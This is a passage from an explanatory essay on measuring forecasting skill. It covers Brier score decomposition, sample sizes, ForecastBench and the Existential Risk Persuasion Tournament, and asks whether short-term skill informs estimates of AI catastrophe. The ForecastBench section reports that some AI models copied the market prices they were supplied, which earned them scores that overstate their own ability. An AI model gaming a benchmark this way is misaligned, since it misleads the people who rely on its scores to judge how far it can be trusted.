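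Rain fell on 40% of the ten days, so a person who said 40% every day would score 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. That score is the uncertainty, which depends only on the events. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its frequency of rain. It rained on 80% of the days she gave 90% and on 0% of the days she gave 10%. Both gaps are 10 points, so miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency of rain and the overall 40%. Both groups are 40 points away, so discrimination is 0.4² = 0.16. Her score is therefore 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.16 = 0.09.

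| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% or 10% on the ten days | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Says 40% on each of the ten days | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Says 10% for a hundred events, ten of which happen | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The person who says 40% every day has no miscalibration but no discrimination either, so her score is simply the uncertainty.

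*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains that both skill terms are also differences between scores. Replacing the first forecaster's 90% and 10% with the frequencies that occurred, 80% and 0%, improves her score from 0.09 to 0.08. That difference of 0.01 is her miscalibration. Her discrimination is 0.16, the difference between 0.08 and the 0.24 scored by someone who always states the base rate.

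Miscalibration is a less serious fault than poor discrimination because other people can correct it. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecasting, point out that a statistical adjustment can bring stated probabilities into line with observed frequencies. Such an adjustment cannot improve how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.

Ten forecasts are too few to measure either quality. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that estimates from a sample overstate how well a forecaster could do after recalibration. A forecaster who sorted the ten days into two groups of five at random would still show an average discrimination of about 0.027, because chance would often put more rainy days in one group than the other. About once in 42 attempts, she would put all four rainy days in the 90% group.

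### Calibrated without knowing anything

Good calibration, even over thousands of questions, doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything. Foster and Vohra showed this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), which treats forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, that chooses the weather.

If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can make it rain on exactly the days when her rule gives a probability below 50%, so she will never be calibrated.

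She can win if she chooses her forecasts partly at random, because the opponent may know her method but can't know what she will choose. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives one of several known ways to do this. In a simple version, she uses only multiples of 10%. Suppose it has rained on 46% of the days to which she gave a 40% chance, so 40% was too low, and on 44% of the days to which she gave 50%, so 50% was too high. She then tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50% for tomorrow.

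Rain improves her record if the coin chose 50% and worsens it if the coin chose 40%. Dry weather does the reverse. The opponent must choose the weather before he sees the coin, so he cannot keep making her errors larger. She can always find such a pair of neighbours unless one of her numbers already matches its record, because 0% can never have been too high and 100% can never have been too low. Somewhere between them, the errors must change from too low to too high.

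With a finer scale and the right odds for the coin, she can bring her probabilities as close to the frequencies as she likes. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove a limit on how fast such methods can work in general. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so she needs about four times as many forecasts to halve it.

This forecaster can pass a calibration test without ever looking at the sky, so passing one cannot prove that someone understands the weather. But few people use such a method, and calibration is still worth having, because a badly calibrated forecaster misleads anyone who trusts her numbers. The method also requires regular feedback, since she chooses each number by checking how well it has matched outcomes so far. She could not use it to find a calibrated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, a question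 that resolves only once.

The method also does not guarantee any discrimination. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) therefore recommend testing expertise by the Brier score instead of by calibration alone.

Foster and Hart also show how one forecaster can exploit another. Whenever the first forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, her rival looks up how often it has rained on the days when she said 90%, and forecasts that frequency instead. In the long run, he keeps her discrimination and removes her miscalibration, so he scores better than she does unless she was already well calibrated. He can do this without knowing anything about the weather. A good Brier score therefore shows that the forecasts contain information, but not that the forecaster found it herself.

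### How many questions it takes

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.081 on their benchmark, while the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. If two forecasters answer the same questions and one is truly better by 0.02 on average, telling them apart takes more questions than most people ever answer.

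On any one question, the difference between their scores will vary widely. A standard deviation of 0.2 is about what we would expect if their forecasts were usually 20 percentage points apart. After n independent questions, the average difference has a standard deviation of 0.2/√n. The better forecaster has a 95% chance of leading when her true advantage is 1.645 times that figure, so

n = (1.645 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 270

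| Shared questions | Chance that the better forecaster leads |
|---|---|
| 20 | 67% |
| 50 | 76% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 270 | 95% |

A lead also has to be large enough to convince outsiders. The two forecasters would need about 785 questions for an 80% chance that the difference passes the usual 5% test of statistical significance. If the true gap were 0.01 instead of 0.02, all these question counts would be four times as large.

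Forecasters who answer different questions are even harder to compare, because one may get easier questions or luckier outcomes. If each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, each must answer about 850 questions for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of having the better average score.

Metaculus has run into this problem in its contests between professional forecasters and AI systems. The professionals won clearly in early 2025, leading by 17.7 points per question. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a 95% confidence interval of 7.0 to 28.3 points. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that by the summer of 2026, the lead of ten professionals over a team of the ten best AI systems had shrunk to 0.26 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time.

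That figure implies that the summer result was uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. The result therefore rules out a lead for the professionals like the one in early 2025, but either side could still be several points ahead. If the true gap were 0.26 points, Metaculus would need about 400 times as many questions to give the better team a 95% chance of leading.

Tournaments with many entrants create another problem, because the winner is usually lucky as well as skilled. Suppose 200 equally skilled people answer 50 questions, and the difference between a person's score and the average entrant's has a standard deviation of 0.2 on each question. The leader's mean score will typically beat the average by about 0.08, four times the gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5.

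In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. One win is weak evidence that this system is the best forecaster. But AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, which is better evidence that AI forecasters have become competitive. The results also changed the mind of Robert de Neufville, who had written in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that AI systems are now close to human performance. He has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

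### Does skill last?

A forecaster who keeps doing well on new questions is less likely to have just been lucky. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) tested how far individual accuracy persists, using two seasons of a contest run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In 2018, 326 volunteers forecast 188 questions, such as who would win Mexico's presidential election. In 2019, 547 paid workers recruited online forecast 398 questions. Questions stayed open for two to three months on average.

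They compared each person's accuracy in the first and second halves of each season's questions. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40 in 2018 and between 0.54 and 0.66 in 2019, depending on the scoring method. At a correlation of 0.4, someone who beat 84% of the others in the first half should expect to beat about 66% in the second. The volunteers answered an average of 14 questions each and the paid workers answered 55, which probably explains part of the difference between the seasons.

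Before they began forecasting, participants took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge, which in 2018 took 51 minutes on average. Himmelstein and colleagues used the test results and data from the early part of each season to predict each person's accuracy in the final part.

| Information used for the prediction | Correlation with later accuracy, 2018 | Correlation with later accuracy, 2019 |
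|---|---|---|
| Psychological tests only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance, simple scoring | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Past performance, adjusted for difficulty and timing | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Adjusted past performance and tests | 0.35 | 0.54 |

Questions become easier to forecast as their resolution dates approach, so someone who answers late can look more skilled than someone who answered early. Once people had a record adjusted for timing, the tests did not improve the prediction.

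Past performance became the better predictor after as few as 20 questions had resolved. This is consistent with the estimate of 270, because improving on a weak psychological test takes much less evidence than ranking two good forecasters. This measure of past performance also included how active people were. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer made, including revisions, predicted her later accuracy better than her past accuracy did. Someone who often revises her forecasts is probably following the news closely.

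The best forecasters can be much better than the rest. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, which the Hindustan Times describes, measured discrimination and found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. But this study and the IARPA contest tested people mainly on events within a year, and Himmelstein and colleagues say it is an open question how well these results apply to other subjects.

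### Can anyone show skill at rare events?

A forecaster's record on elections and prices may be weak evidence of how they judge very small risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay for AI as Normal Technology that no realistic record could show that a forecaster exaggerates such risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always knows the true probability and states it. G knows it too but never says less than 1%. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the log rule, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier rule. They conclude that nobody could detect G's exaggeration.

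These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. To see how much this matters, write ε for G's minimum of 0.01 and p for the true probability of an event below it. The average penalty G pays on such an event is

log rule: D(p ‖ ε)

Brier rule: (ε − p)²

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the value of information, here with natural logarithms. F and G give identical forecasts for the 99% of events with probabilities above 1%. Averaged over all events, F's advantage per question is therefore only about ε²/4 under the log rule and ε³/3 under the Brier rule. The number of questions needed is

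n = 1.645² × variance / advantage²

where the variance is that of the difference between F's score and G's on one question each. If they answer different questions, this is the sum of the variances of their separate scores. Those scores vary a great deal because events with a 60% chance, say, sometimes happen and sometimes don't. If F and G answer the same questions, they tie on 99% of them and this luck cancels out.

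| | Log rule | Brier rule |
|---|---|---|
| F's average advantage per question | 0.000025 | 0.00000033 |
| Variance, different questions | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Questions needed by each, different questions | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Variance, same questions | ε²/4 = 0.000025 | ε⁴/3 = 0.0000000033 |
| Questions needed, same questions | 110,000 | 81,000 |
| Questions needed, same questions, all with probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

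Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the log rule is lower than the 2.2 billion here because they were estimating orders of magnitude and left out constant factors. Asking both forecasters the same questions reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of about 20,000 under the log rule and more than 20 million under the Brier rule. Also excluding questions with probabilities above 1% reduces the number by another factor of a hundred.

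The formula is rough for rare events, because only five or six out of 1,100 would happen. A more exact calculation for the log rule raises 1,100 to about 1,400 and 110,000 to about 140,000. An organisation could still collect this many cases for some kinds of rare event, such as bankruptcies of large companies.

Larger overestimates are easier to detect. Narayanan and Kapoor also compare a forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% with one who puts it at one in a million. Suppose the two gave these same forecasts for each of 300 independent events, and none of the events happened. If the 1% forecasts were right, the chance of that would have been only 5%. So a habit of overestimating rare risks is detectable in principle, if the forecaster has answered enough questions about independent, rare events.

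No one has such a record for catastrophes, however, because forecasters do not have hundreds of separate disasters to assess in advance that could each kill a tenth of humanity. Researchers could write 300 questions about smaller disasters, but many of the events would share causes. One war could trigger a famine, a financial crisis and several coups. If the outcomes had an average correlation of just 0.05, 300 questions would provide about as much information as 19 independent ones. Even a good record on those questions would not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that AI extinction has no reference class of similar past events.

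They also argue that scoring rules give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Because the log rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecast of 0% if the event happens, a forecaster risks far more by going too low than by saying 1% when the truth is one in a million. They infer that an unsure forecaster should state the high end of her range.

A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for stating the average of her range, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the average is about 0.5%. That is the chance she actually gives the event, so she is not exaggerating when she states it. It looks like the high end of her range because it is half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that readers may mistake her 0.5% for a precise estimate.

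### A score that rewards copying

ForecastBench, the benchmark on which superforecasters scored 0.081, has enough questions to avoid many sample-size problems. The Forecasting Research Institute gives forecasters 500 new questions every two weeks. Half concern statistical series such as inflation, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For each market question, AI systems in the tournament also receive the market's forecast, usually from ten days before their answers are due.

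Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that several models copied the market price they were given. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Of its 122 forecasts, 26 matched the price exactly, and the median difference was half a percentage point. Because prediction markets are accurate, copying them earned GPT-4.5 a good score, but that score was little evidence of its own forecasting ability.

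The dispute grew in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and Cassi's ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast even on market questions. The institute cautioned that its human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned to collect new superforecasts in the autumn.

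Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, with few chances to revise, although they normally do better in teams. It also objected that the institute had not examined whether the leading systems were still copying. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company added that some superforecasters had warned that the design made an early AI win more likely for reasons unrelated to skill.

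Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its question about copying was fair. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting the supplied price unchanged. ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100, on which perfect forecasts score 100. The figures below are for market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index |
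|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the supplied price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Always answering 50% would score about 50, so the test models showed almost no skill on these questions without the market price. With the price, they gained more than 16 points, reaching 68.1, but they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. Someone who saw only the 68.1 could easily mistake the market's knowledge for the models' own.

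Dominus also compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market, question by question. Of these, 442 were worse than the market by more than chance would explain, and none was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. But the test used the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price the forecasters had received, so it set a harder standard than copying the price they had. By the fairer standard of the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying that price.

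The two strongest results came from Cassi and the superforecasters. Each would be statistically significant if considered alone, which Dominus argues is justified because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited in 2024 before anyone had seen their results, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had scored well, probably on many of the same questions.

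A system whose forecast is close to the price may have copied it, looked up a newer price, or reached the same conclusion independently. The superforecasters saw the price too, and some cited it in their explanations. A fair measure of any forecaster's contribution is how far they scored above 70.9, and Dominus recommends showing that score on the leaderboard.

The index can also change without new forecasts. Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Newly resolved questions had turned out harder for the market, and ForecastBench had adjusted everyone's scores accordingly.

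Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions as well as the market did. According to the system's own explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The test used past decisions, and *AI forecasting in 2026* generally cautions against trusting such tests because information about the outcome can leak to the model, though the newspaper took steps to prevent this.

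According to Good Judgment, Superforecasters have beaten the market on interest-rate decisions. Before a rate cut in September 2025, they put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s. If the market's figure was 92%, they scored only 0.12 bits better than the market under the log rule, and they would have received an infinite penalty if the cut had not happened.

Copying a good market is sensible for someone who only wants an accurate forecast, but it becomes a problem when people use the score to decide whether to trust the forecaster on a question no market can answer. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), Scott Alexander writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and asks how quickly that success fades on other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional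 questions, the kind that cruxes require, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A system looking for a forecast of human extinction by 2100 to copy could find the 1% on Metaculus, which comes from people who can collect points only if humanity survives.

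## Whether short-term skill carries over to long-term questions

Suppose a forecaster has an excellent record on elections and oil prices that isn't due to luck or copying. Her record supports her estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 only if whatever made her accurate on those questions also helps with this one.

Short-term forecasting skill most plausibly carries over to long-term questions when similar causes are at work in both. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones, and the same physics governs both. They can therefore estimate how often large asteroids strike from how often small ones do, and someone who forecasts small impacts well is worth listening to about large ones.

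The forecaster also needs usable evidence for long-term questions. A month before an election she has polls, but ten years before it she may not know who the candidates will be. Her skill at reading polls doesn't help her then, even though the question is still about an election.

To carry over to long-term questions, a forecaster's skill must also survive without frequent feedback. Someone who forecasts inflation every month learns twelve times a year whether she was too confident, while someone who forecasts events in 2100 may never find out. Long-term questions also require combining risks over many years, which short-term questions hardly test. If a forecaster thinks nuclear war has a 1% chance each year, and that the years are independent, her estimate for a century should be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*,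 Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) expect people who are less comfortable with probability to take shortcuts, such as averaging the yearly risks, which gives 1% for the whole century. Someone could make that mistake and still have a good record on one-year questions.

### The election forecaster and the aliens

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, imagine a forecaster with a highly accurate record on elections who announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Her record would not make anyone take that prediction more seriously, and they think the same is true of forecasts of human extinction from AI.

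Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has no reference class, meaning a set of similar past events from which to estimate a probability. A car insurer can use the accidents of other drivers in the same city, and can tolerate a 20% change in the estimate if a different set of drivers is used. Political events are harder to classify. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could compare its situation with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI extinction, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

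One reply is that good forecasters have habits that do not depend on the subject. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* summarises research on the tournament that identified the first superforecasters. The most accurate forecasters were more open-minded than the rest and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. Training in probability and working in teams also helped. People can use all of this when thinking about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such methods work in geopolitics, but argue that no amount of training produces good forecasts where there is little useful evidence.

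The alien example is more persuasive than it should be, because the forecaster makes a startling claim and gives no reasons. It shows that a good record can't replace evidence, but records may still help in choosing between two people who have studied the same arguments about AI and disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who takes these estimates seriously should prefer the superforecasters' figures to the AI experts', because research has found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. That advice assumes that some short-term forecasting skill carries over to long-term questions.

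### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether short-term forecasting skill carries over to long-term questions. It ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers later merged the groups and asked for new forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For the long-term questions, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

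The estimates of extinction through AI by 2100 varied enormously:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | near 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The two medians differ by a factor of eight, but the AI experts' upper quartile is 48 times their lower quartile. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster.

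*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median estimate for the chance of extinction from any cause as 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Few people know all three subjects well, so some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in people's general attitude to danger.

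The experts were not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

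Another reader pointed out that when the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds (such as 1 in 1,000) instead of percentages made the estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought the tournament's participants would be less sensitive to wording, but nobody had tested this. If an estimate depends heavily on how the question is worded, the forecaster's skill can't explain much of it.

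Four months of argument changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) observe that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong. But someone who honestly believes that AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would give the same pattern of forecasts. The worried participants also overestimated how worried the others were about the long-run risk, which was a clear mistake about other people's opinions but not about AI.

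### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which summarises a September 2025 accuracy report, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between someone in the middle of a ranking and someone who beats 57% of the others. These questions therefore don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for preferring superforecasters to specialists.

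Members of the public did much worse than both groups. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile.

Yet individual participants could not beat two very simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the present trend will continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

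When many of the events in a forecasting contest don't happen, people who habitually expect no change score well, whether or not they understand AI. The short-term scores are therefore a doubtful guide to judgement about extinction.

Both groups badly underestimated how well AI would perform. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three standard tests, and to an AI winning a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025.

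| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Questions from many academic subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading comprehension of long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress rather than too little. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

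### A correlation near zero

The institute also checked whether participants' short-term accuracy was correlated with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result is weaker than it looks, because short-term accuracy is a noisy measure of skill. The share of the variation in people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them is called the reliability of the score. Noise shrinks a correlation according to the formula

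observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

If a test of forecasting skill has a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.13. That reliability is a reasonable guess, since Ma (2024) found values from 0.06 to 0.56 for the sets of forecasting questions that asked for probabilities.

If the true correlation were zero, a sample of 169 people would still often show a correlation of 0.1 or more in either direction by chance. If the true correlation were 0.2, a tournament of this size would have only about a 37% chance of finding a statistically significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 490 people.

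More questions would make the scores more reliable. *The forecasting proficiency test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell good forecasters apart reliably, and the tournament had 38. Many of the tournament's questions were related, since one surprise about language models could decide several answers. If the outcomes had an average correlation of 0.1, the 38 questions would provide about as much information as eight independent ones.

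The participants' skill also varied little, because the organisers had selected people who were already good forecasters or knew the subject. If the correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.4 among people in general, but skill varied only half as much among the participants, the correlation within the tournament would be about 0.21. Noise would reduce it further, to about 0.13. Including the public would widen the range of skill, but their estimates of extinction risk change a millionfold depending on how the question is worded.

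The result counts against a strong relationship. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.38, and a tournament with 169 participants would almost certainly detect it. So among people like these, it is unlikely that nearly all good short-term forecasters are on the same side of the dispute about AI. There could still be a modest tendency in either direction.

Records from outside the tournament don't settle the matter either. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement listed some forecasters who had done especially well in other contests, including the team Samotsvety and the combined forecasts on Metaculus. These forecasters put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny, and that someone who shared their worry was more likely to notice these examples.

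### Should the AI questions count for more?

Hydrogen prices have little to do with AI, so perhaps only accuracy on AI questions should affect whom we trust about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree. They accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably continue to do so, because milestones are neither unique nor rare.

The experts did clearly better than the superforecasters on the four AI outcomes, giving each result between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, or six bits of evidence in the experts' favour. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in AI. If they amounted to a single surprise, the evidence would be nearer 1.5 bits.

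Three bits would be enough to move someone from 0.38% to 3%, but it would be a mistake to apply these bits directly to extinction. They favour the experts' view of how fast AI improves. The risk of catastrophe also depends on what happens afterwards:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe | powerful AI)

In the Forecasting Research Institute's later experiment, sceptics and concerned participants agreed that powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100. If a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% became certain that such AI was coming, and nothing else changed, her estimate would rise only to 0.13%. Her estimate is low because she thinks people will probably survive powerful AI. A test of mathematics or reading can hardly show whether she is right about that.

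Some sceptics worried less about survival because they expected societies to have a long time to adapt, so they have reason to worry more if AI arrives early. The questions about AI progress should therefore matter most to people whose low estimates of the risk depend on slow progress.

Choosing the questions after seeing the results can also mislead. Someone who looked only at hydrogen and carbon capture could conclude that enthusiasm for their own fields distorts experts' forecasts. The questions due in 2030 will allow a fairer test, because people can agree now which ones are relevant. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, or 3.2 bits, if he does, and the superforecasters by only 0.12 bits if he does not.

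A single tournament cannot show whether people learn from their mistakes. A panel of experts announced by the Forecasting Research Institute could, because it will forecast AI progress repeatedly. If the experts keep underestimating AI's results on the standard tests, readers can correct for the error. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's success in exams does not even let us predict whether it will replace workers. If they are right, experts could underestimate every test result and still expect AGI too early.

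### Grading the futurists

Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, where the superforecasters got their name, covered one to six months. A more direct way to study long-term forecasting is to look at forecasts that people made decades ago. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that we can learn very little from the old exercises.

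Some of the forecasts he found were clear enough to grade. One from 1980 was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, when it actually reached about 6.1 billion. Others were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Depending on what "high-IQ" means, a chess computer might count, or no machine built in the twentieth century might.

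Even precise forecasts were sometimes impossible to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources researchers found for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. The old forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so researchers cannot measure their calibration. Without a simple rule to compare the predictions with, nobody can tell whether they were difficult. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, but had trouble learning from that too.

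Karnofsky, who made the bet on economic growth with Caplan, tried a simpler approach with Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research. They graded the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky explains that all three had thought about technology somewhat like AI, and that none was famous merely for having been right, since a list of people famous for correct predictions would include many who were lucky.

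He judged their record to be about what one would expect from thoughtful people trying something they had not specialised in. He thinks the arguments about advanced AI are more careful than theirs were and so should do better. Even if these arguments are only as good, he thinks society should give them much more attention.

Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, also examined past futurists, because few people now making 10- to 50-year predictions have track records of their own. He concluded that the futurists' record was quite bad, and that this counts against today's attempts to plan for the distant future.

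The measured accuracy of old predictions depends a lot on how strictly the grader reads them. Asimov wrote in 1964 that people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and photographs and read passages from books, which almost anyone would call a success. But Heinlein mentioned mass space travel while discussing retirement on the Moon, and a grader has to decide whether that was a separate prediction. Suppose that of a hundred predictions, 30 are clearly right, 30 are clearly wrong and 40 are vague. A generous grader could report 70% correct and a strict one 30%, and someone who left out the vague ones would report 50%.

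Even if reviewers agreed more closely on whether these long-range predictions came true, that would not show whether short-term skill carries over. Researchers would also need to know how well the same people forecast events a year ahead, and writers like Asimov left no scored record of such forecasts.

### Forecasts that waited twenty-five years

Muehlhauser thought Tetlock's research came closest to a fair test, but when Tetlock published his main results in 2005, none of the 25-year forecasts had come due. Tetlock and colleagues have since graded some of them. Tetlock had asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether various countries' borders would change.

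Specialists in nuclear weapons did clearly better than the others on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Calibration was almost the same in the two groups, and the specialists' advantage came from discrimination (0.046 against 0.023). At 10 and 25 years, the specialists also easily beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that used the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time.

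Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage. They scored 0.097 and the non-specialists 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. Accuracy also declined faster on border questions, where the average Brier score rose by about 0.005 for each extra year ahead, compared with 0.002 on the nuclear ones. Part of the rise on border questions would occur even if skill didn't fade, because more borders change in 25 years than in five, which makes the outcomes less certain.

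So skill lasted longer on the subject where knowledge helped at short range, which is some direct evidence that short-term skill can carry over. But the comparison covers only two subjects, and the nuclear result depends on very few events. The statistical test used 126 combinations of country and period, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. A specialist who had followed those three weapons programmes closely could do very well.

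The ranking might also have changed if history had gone slightly differently. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and the specialists' lead grew. When they recalculated as if there had been a nuclear war, the lead disappeared. They describe their study as a way to start a conversation, and list small samples and forecasters' limited time to think among its faults.

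The study was also limited to subjects where long-range forecasting had a reasonable chance of success. Borders and nuclear status change slowly and have known causes. The researchers kept only subjects where between 5% and 25% of cases change within 25 years, which would exclude any event that has never happened.

The forecasters also could not express the differences that matter most in the dispute over AI. They had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of their answers were zero. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% would both have become 0%. Tetlock used the same scale in 1997 to ask about the use of nuclear weapons in combat over the next 100 years, and the last of those forecasts will come due in 2097.

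## Weighing experts by their record

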